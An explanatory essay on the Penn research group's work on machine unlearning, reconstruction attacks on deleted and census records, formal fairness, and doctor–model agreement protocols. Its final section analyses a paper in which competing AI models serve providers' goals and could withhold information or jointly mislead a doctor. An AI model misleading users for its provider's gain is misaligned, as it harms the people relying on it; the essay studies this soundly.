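Someone who gave a company their data may later want it deleted. Removing the record from a database isn't enough if the company has already trained a model on it, and retraining the model after every request takes a lot of computation. Machine unlearning aims to remove the record's effect on the model with less computation.

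In *Descent-to-Delete* (2020), Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi required the published model to be almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted record. They applied the formula for differential privacy, with ε and δ, to two procedures (updating and retraining) instead of two datasets. Antonio Ginart and colleagues had proposed this kind of guarantee a year earlier.

To delete a record, the algorithm starts from the current model and takes a fixed number of gradient steps, which are small changes to the model's parameters that reduce its error on the remaining data. It then adds random noise drawn from a bell curve to every parameter before publishing the model.

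The simplest version assumes that the error, plotted against the parameters, forms a bowl with one lowest point. Deleting one of n records moves that point by at most an amount proportional to 1/n, and each gradient step covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the new lowest point.

Suppose each deletion moves the lowest point by at most one unit, and each step halves the model's distance from it. A model within 1/31 of a unit of the old lowest point is at most 32/31 from the new one. Five steps divide that distance by 32, bringing the model back to within 1/31, so the error never builds up, no matter how many people ask for deletion. A retrained model is also within 1/31 of the lowest point, so the noise has to hide a gap of at most 2/31. More steps make the gap smaller, so the model needs less noise and is more accurate.

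In earlier methods, either the running time or the error grew with the number of deletion requests. The new algorithm avoids this, but its simplest version has to keep a secret copy of the model without noise, from which it starts the next update. Another version saves only the noisy model but needs somewhat more steps. Neither guarantee covers deep neural networks, whose error functions aren't convex, or bowl-shaped.

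### How deletion can expose people

Even perfect retraining can leak information about the person whose data was deleted to someone who sees the model before and after. Suppose ten employees earn an average of $50,000. One asks to be left out, and the average for the other nine is $48,000. The employee who was left out must earn $500,000 − $432,000 = $68,000.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) showed that the same kind of comparison works on trained models. In a simple linear model, the change in the parameters reflects the deleted record in a predictable way. An attacker with the parameters from before and after the deletion, and some public data from a similar population, can often recover the record almost exactly. The researchers fully retrained their models, so a flaw in the deletion method can't explain the result.

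After a record was deleted from a simple model, the team could reconstruct recognisable images from three standard collections. Such models had seemed safe, and an attack that tried only to find out whether someone's record had been used to train one did little better than guessing. In this case, asking for deletion may leave a person worse off than doing nothing.

Kearns, Morgenstern, Roth and Wu were all co-authors, so the Penn collaboration continued after Morgenstern and Wu had moved to other universities. Bertran and Tang, both at Amazon, led the work. The other names are in alphabetical order, so the order doesn't indicate how much Kearns contributed.

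Neel and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem in 2020. They pointed out that guaranteeing the updated model matches a retrained one doesn't limit what someone can learn by comparing the models from before and after a deletion. The noise in their algorithm does limit this, because it makes the two models together (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. That protection weakens as an observer sees more versions.

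An attacker may not have the old model, though. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) says it is often unrealistic to assume access to it, since companies usually discard the old version, and studies what the new model leaks by itself. This objection is weaker when other people have already downloaded the old model.

Recent work has also found risks to people who never asked for deletion. The attack in *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) only needs to query the old and new models, which together reveal more about who remains in the data than either does alone. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports increased risks to the remaining data in tests of five unlearning algorithms on six datasets.

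*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem. It constructs tasks that are safe as long as nobody deletes anything. Once deletion is allowed, an attacker who controls a few records can ask to delete them and reconstruct nearly everyone else's, even though the system behaves exactly as if it had been retrained without the deleted records. The paper proposes a definition that explicitly protects the people whose records remain and still permits useful tasks such as computing sums. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) likewise requires both that answers reflect the remaining data and that the sequence of answers reveals little about anyone.

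### Reconstructing census records

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Each is a count of people with some property, such as boys under five on a particular block, which makes it a statistical query in Kearns's sense. Dick, Dwork, Kearns, Roth, Wu and colleagues tested whether someone could work backwards from precise counts to individual records in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022, published in a journal in 2023).

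Their program starts with random records and adjusts them until their totals match the published ones as closely as possible. It does this 100 times, then ranks the records by how often they appear. The team adapted a method that Kearns, Roth and others had developed for the opposite purpose of producing artificial data that protects privacy.

Because the real responses are confidential, the researchers tested the attack on a synthetic file of 312 million records that the Bureau had made to resemble the 2010 census. They chose 300 blocks and one census tract from each state, a larger area that typically has a few thousand people. A match had to be exact on age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and type of housing. When it didn't also have to be in the right block, an average of over 90% of the top-ranked records in the tracts were correct, even when the list was half as long as the number of distinct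 records.

A high match rate means little if most people in an area are alike, so the team compared the attack with guesses based on other people. The attack did better than guesses based on the county, the state or the whole country. For a harder comparison, they split each tract's records in half at random and used one half to guess the other. The attack did worse than this method when it started from random records, but better when it started from the half used for guessing. On 15 datasets from the American Community Survey, which is more detailed but covers only a sample of the population, the attack did better even when it started from random records.

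In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction* (2023), Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues repeated the census experiments and counted how many people shared each record. The records at the top of the ranking were generally the most common, and in one block about 800 people shared the same one. Knowing that such a record exists doesn't tell an attacker which person it belongs to. People with unusual records are most at risk, and their records didn't appear near the top.

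Dick and his co-authors replied that an attacker may not need to tell people apart. If two 46-year-old married men of the same race and education have identical records in a survey, anyone who reconstructs that record learns both men's income and citizenship. Sánchez and colleagues answered that the attacker must also know that both men took part, and must rule out other records with the same public details but different private ones. Their rerun produced between 4 and 48 times as many false records as there were distinct true ones.

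That last figure overstates the attacker's difficulty, because it includes records that appeared only once in 100 attempts, which the ranking puts at the bottom. But the critics are right that a match does not by itself show harm. The study showed that precise totals can reveal many records, but it did not measure how often an attacker could learn something private about a named person. Historians of the census point out in *It's None of Their Damn Business* that there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau revealing an identified person's responses from census data. This is somewhat reassuring, though a successful attacker would have little reason to announce it.

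The study came too late to have caused the Bureau to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the Bureau began discussions in 2016 and simulated its own attack on the 2010 data in 2018. About 46% of the reconstructed records matched real ones, and critics argued that guessing might do as well, which is why Dick and colleagues made so many comparisons. Their study did influence the later debate, and the Bureau's chief scientist and her predecessor endorsed its conclusions in a 2023 article.

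US policy has since moved the other way. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibited the Census Bureau from adding noise to any new statistical product. The Bureau must now protect people mainly by publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or grouping ages, and withhold figures only as a last resort. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping records between areas, the method that protected the 2010 census.

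Rounding makes reconstruction harder but doesn't by itself provide the guarantee in the 2006 definition. The data users' association APDU warned in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that the result will be less privacy, less usable data or both. The Bureau plans to release trial data for public comment in mid-2027, before it decides how to protect the 2030 census data.

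## The approach outside Penn and in newer work on AI

In May 2026 Kearns listed 40 former members of his group on his home page. Nineteen held faculty posts and 14 worked for companies. Seth Neel was at Harvard Business School, Jamie Morgenstern at the University of Washington, and Steven Wu and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon.

Jobs are weak evidence of influence, since people often move on to other questions. Later papers with Kearns are better evidence, though they don't show who influenced whom. Wu left Penn in 2017, but Roth's CV lists seven papers by Kearns, Roth and Wu from 2021 to 2024, six of them on privacy. Shuai Tang of Amazon co-wrote five of the seven, so the collaboration may have come as much from Kearns and Roth's work for Amazon as from Wu's years at Penn. Morgenstern published three papers with Kearns and Roth in 2023 and 2024. The last paper on the CV by Kearns and Neel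 is from 2021, and the last by Kearns and Heidari is from 2018.

### Former members at work

Matthew Joseph, Roth's former student, is now a researcher at Google. Google Research lists seven of his papers with abstracts, all about differential privacy. None is about fairness, the subject of his papers with Kearns.

One of them is about adding up lists of numbers, one list per person. The usual method scales down any list above a set size and adds noise in proportion to that limit. Raising the limit therefore adds noise, but lowering it can distort the total. If two people contribute +10 and −10 and the limit is 1, the scaled-down values still add up to the true total of 0. If both contribute +10, the result is 2 instead of 20. Joseph and his co-authors therefore choose the limit by privately measuring how far the oversized contributions point in the same direction, and weighing that against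 the noise a higher limit would add.

Another paper, from 2022, describes an algorithm that privately ranks the k most common items out of d. It picks a whole ranking at random, with accurate rankings more likely to be chosen. With 10,000 items and a top ten, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible rankings, far too many to list. The algorithm avoids listing them and takes on the order of dk log k + d log d steps, a few hundred thousand in this example.

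Joseph has also worked on the shuffle model, in which people randomise their own data and a trusted intermediary mixes up the messages before anyone analyses them. One of his methods for this model is much more accurate than the local model allows, and sometimes as accurate as the central model. This work directly continues his research with Roth on local privacy. But Joseph did not bring differential privacy to Google. In an undated research statement, *Foundations for Private, Fair, and Robust Data Science*, Roth names Google and Apple as the first companies to use it on a large scale.

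Ryan Rogers, whom Kearns and Roth co-advised, became a differential privacy engineer at LinkedIn. His job is a clear example of the group's expertise reaching a company, but Roth probably deserves most of the credit, because Kearns did not co-author any of the papers by Rogers and Roth listed on Roth's CV.

Hadi Elzayn, another former doctoral student, extended the study of unfair decisions to the IRS, the US tax authority. He and six co-authors, some of them at the Treasury, released *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* in 2023. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated it from people's names and where they lived. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

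Most of the gap came from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing whom to audit. Looking for the largest amounts of unreported tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black claimants, but looking for wrongly claimed credits tended to. In May 2023 the IRS commissioner told the Senate that the agency's initial findings also pointed to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers. The study resembles the Penn work in tracing unfairness to the goal someone gave an algorithm. But Elzayn did it after leaving Penn, with other collaborators, so Kearns's influence on it is only plausible.

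Former members have also produced work that uses written documentation rather than formulas or algorithms. Morgenstern and Jenn Wortman Vaughan, with Timnit Gebru and four others, wrote *Datasheets for Datasets*, first released in 2018. It proposes that datasets come with datasheets, as electronic components do. Whoever makes a dataset answers written questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected it and what others should use it for. A lender can learn from a datasheet that its records come from a single city, which no limit on error rates would reveal, but the datasheet can't stop the lender from using them.

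### Apple and Amazon

Roth consulted for Apple and Facebook, among others, between 2016 and 2020. He says in his research statement that he advised Apple as it built differential privacy into iOS 10, its 2016 phone software, and advised a Facebook project on sharing election data with researchers. This consulting connected theory directly to practice, but it was Roth's work. Kearns was chief scientist of a trading firm, MANA Partners, from June 2016 to March 2018.

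Kearns and Roth became Amazon Scholars, a paid role for academics, in the summer of 2020. Kearns works on fairness, privacy and other "responsible AI" topics at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. Roth had held an Amazon research award in 2019–2020 for work on practical fairness guarantees. They therefore have inside knowledge of the responsible AI work they describe at Amazon, but also a financial interest in the company.

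The clearest product of this work is a method for making private artificial data. The census study later turned this method into an attack. Kearns, Roth and five others published the method in 2021 and received a US patent for it in November 2022.

Kearns's influence on Amazon's products is harder to judge. His list of press coverage includes two AWS launches. In December 2022, AWS introduced service cards, which describe what an AI service is for and where it may fail. In November 2023, it added differential privacy to a service that lets companies analyse their combined data without showing each other the records. Both launches fit his role, but he lists any article that concerns his work or quotes him, so the list doesn't establish that he designed either. The service cards are also closer to datasheets than to a fairness condition.

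Companies have the same problem as the IRS, because they often don't know their customers' race. Most group fairness conditions are useless without that information. In *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2022), Kearns, Roth and four co-authors studied how to train a model to be fair by race when the people training it have no data on race.

Language models pose a newer difficulty for fairness research. A 2025 paper by Kearns and six others, from the *poster sessions* of AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, describes using the instructions and examples in a prompt to make language models fairer to groups when they make predictions from tables of data. A condition such as statistical parity still makes sense for this task, because the output is a countable decision about a person. It is much less clear what to count when a model writes an essay or a reference letter.

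Kearns has also written four essays for Amazon Science, the company's research site. The first, in May 2023, was about responsible AI in the generative era, and the second, written with Roth that November, was about lessons learned at AWS. *Scientific Frontiers of Agentic AI*, on models that carry out tasks for people, followed in September 2025. In March 2026 he and Roth published *How AI Is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, which his students now read. The subject matters to them professionally because proving theorems is a large part of their group's work.

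### The Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing

Researchers who write formal definitions also have their own conference. *FORC* (2019), a call for papers on Roth's blog, announced the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing as a forum for mathematical work on computation and society. The call was for definitions, algorithms, trade-offs, and proofs of what no algorithm can do, which is very close to the formal-definition approach.

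The call does not list a founder. The steering committee's 12 members included Dwork, Nissim, Reingold and Roth's adviser Blum, but not Kearns or Roth. Roth chaired the committee of 17 that chose the papers, and Kearns, Wu and Vaughan were members.

The first meeting, planned for Harvard in June 2020, moved online because of the pandemic. In his preface to *1st Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2020), Roth argued that theory is badly needed because good definitions of privacy and fairness are hard to find. The committee accepted 17 papers. Ten appeared in full, and the rest appeared only as one-page abstracts, an option their authors chose and which left them free to submit the papers elsewhere. According to *FORC 2020 Program* (2020), Kearns chaired one keynote session, and Rakesh Vohra, his co-director at the Warren Center, gave another keynote.

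Huijia Lin writes in the preface to *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2026) that 22 papers were chosen from 45 submissions. About half concern privacy, including *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, which received an honourable mention. Two of Kearns's former group members, Ira Globus-Harris and Jess Sorrell, helped choose the papers, and a third, Alexander Tolbert, co-wrote one on lending.

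Roth now sits on the steering committee and the three-person executive committee. Kearns is on neither and has contributed mainly as an author. Roth's CV lists four papers at the symposium between 2021 and 2025, all written with Kearns, and one of them won the best paper award in 2024. The group has helped build this community, but so have the researchers who invented differential privacy and individual fairness.

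### Getting a doctor and a model to agree

Roth and several students now apply the formal-definition approach to people who work with AI models. Kearns co-advises two of the students, Natalie Collina and Mirah Shi, and co-advised a third, Varun Gupta. He did not co-author the two papers that follow, so his influence on them is plausible but indirect.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, imagine a doctor using a predictive model. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor can observe things that the model can't access, such as how a patient reacts to touch. If the doctor's judgment and the model's prediction differ, neither should automatically override the other.

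Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem and later work based on it show that two perfectly rational people with the same starting beliefs will come to agree if they keep telling each other their estimates. Few doctors are perfectly rational, so Collina and her co-authors replace that assumption with a form of calibration, which also underlies multicalibration.

In their protocol, each day brings a new patient. The model estimates the chance of, say, a relapse. The doctor replies with her own estimate, the model revises its estimate, and so on until their estimates are within ε of each other. Later they both learn what happened. Conversation calibration requires that, among all patients for whom the model estimated 70% in a given round just after the doctor estimated 40%, about 70% relapse. The same must hold for every other pair of estimates, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

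Calibration forces the two to agree because every disagreement makes the estimates more accurate. Suppose there are ten such days, and seven of the patients relapse. The average squared error is (7 × 0.6² + 3 × 0.4²) / 10 = 0.30 for the doctor's 40% and (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21 for the model's 70%. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.7 and 0.4.

So each round in which the two differ by more than ε reduces the average squared error on the days still in dispute by more than ε². If those days make up more than a fraction δ of all days, the average squared error over all days falls by more than δε². That average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so this can happen in at most 1/(δε²) rounds.

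This worst-case limit isn't very practical. Agreeing to within ten percentage points on 90% of days could take 1 / (0.1 × 0.1²) = 1,000 rounds. If the estimates cover d different outcomes, the limit is d times as large.

A second version suits a busy doctor better because she only has to name the treatment she prefers. The conversation ends when each side considers the other's choice nearly as good as its own. The limit here is 1/(δε) rounds, or 100 with the same numbers, and it doesn't depend on the number of outcomes.

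Collina and colleagues prove that any existing model can be converted efficiently into one that meets its half of the condition, whoever it talks to. The paper assumes the doctor meets the other half. This is a much weaker assumption than perfect rationality, but a consistently overconfident doctor would violate it, and the paper has no experiments with people to show how often that happens.

### Competition between misaligned models

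The doctor's model in that protocol is meant to be accurate, but a drug company's model might be meant to sell drugs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a user can get the benefits of a model that shares her goals when every model on the market has different goals.

They assume that the models' biases roughly cancel out. For each action a and state of the world y, let u(a, y) be the outcome's value to the user and Uᵢ(a, y) its value to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

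|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every a and y. The paper calls this approximate market alignment. No single provider has to be close to the user.

Suppose two companies, X and Y, each make one drug. Half of all patients do better on X and half on Y, but the doctor can't tell which patients are which. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the patient and the wrong one 0.4. Each company's model scores a prescription by its value to the patient, plus 0.2 if it is for the company's own drug and minus 0.2 if it is for the rival's. The average of the two scores is exactly the value to the patient, so ε is 0.

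The providers first commit simultaneously to how their models will answer. The doctor sees these commitments, decides how to question the models, talks to each one separately and then prescribes. The paper looks at Nash equilibria, in which no provider could gain by changing only its own model.

The models cannot both keep the doctor ignorant in equilibrium. If they did, and she always prescribed X, patients would get 0.5 on average, company X would get 0.7 and company Y would get 0.3. If Y's model then gave her accurate information, she would always choose the right drug, and the patients and both companies would each get 0.6, a gain of 0.3 for Y.

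The general proof follows the same idea. If any provider switches to a fully helpful model, the user learns her best action and takes it. In an equilibrium, no provider would gain from that switch, so a weighted average of the providers' values wouldn't rise either. That average is nearly the user's own value, so Collina and colleagues can show that she loses at most 2ε in the equilibrium compared with having a fully helpful model.

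The assumption fails when all the providers share a bias. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, and both companies get another 0.2 whenever she prescribes any drug. Averaging can't remove a preference they share. The smallest possible ε is now 0.1, so the guarantee allows a loss of 0.2, twice what the information was worth in the example. The definition of equilibrium also covers only one provider changing its model at a time, so it doesn't address companies that agree to mislead the doctor together.

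The first result requires that a helpful model could teach the user exactly which action is best. A second result needs only good estimates of how valuable each action is, but the user must report her beliefs honestly and choose partly at random, favouring actions that look better. A number λ sets how strongly she favours them. With λ = 10 and two actions, she loses at most 0.07 by choosing at random. But the guarantee also weakens by e^(4λη) − 1, where η is the largest error in her estimates. That is 0.04 if η is 0.001 and 0.49 if η is 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee is of little use unless the estimates are extremely accurate.

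In a third version, the user tries all the models and then signs up with the best one. This gives a similar guarantee without assumptions about who knows what, because each provider wants to be chosen. It is also the closest to how people buy AI services.

Collina and colleagues tested the main assumption on 1,000 ethical scenarios. They used a language model with a hand-written prompt to simulate the human, and up to 100 rephrased versions of the prompt to simulate imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted mixture of the AIs matched the simulated human much better than the best single AI did. The result was the same with film ratings and with real people's answers to opinion polls.

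The best mixture can never fit worse than the best single model, because a mixture can put all its weight on one model. The interesting finding is therefore how much better it fitted. The poll data are the most convincing, because both the people and the disagreements were real. In the first experiment, all the "AIs" came from rewording one prompt, so their errors may cancel out more neatly than those of AIs from companies with products to sell.
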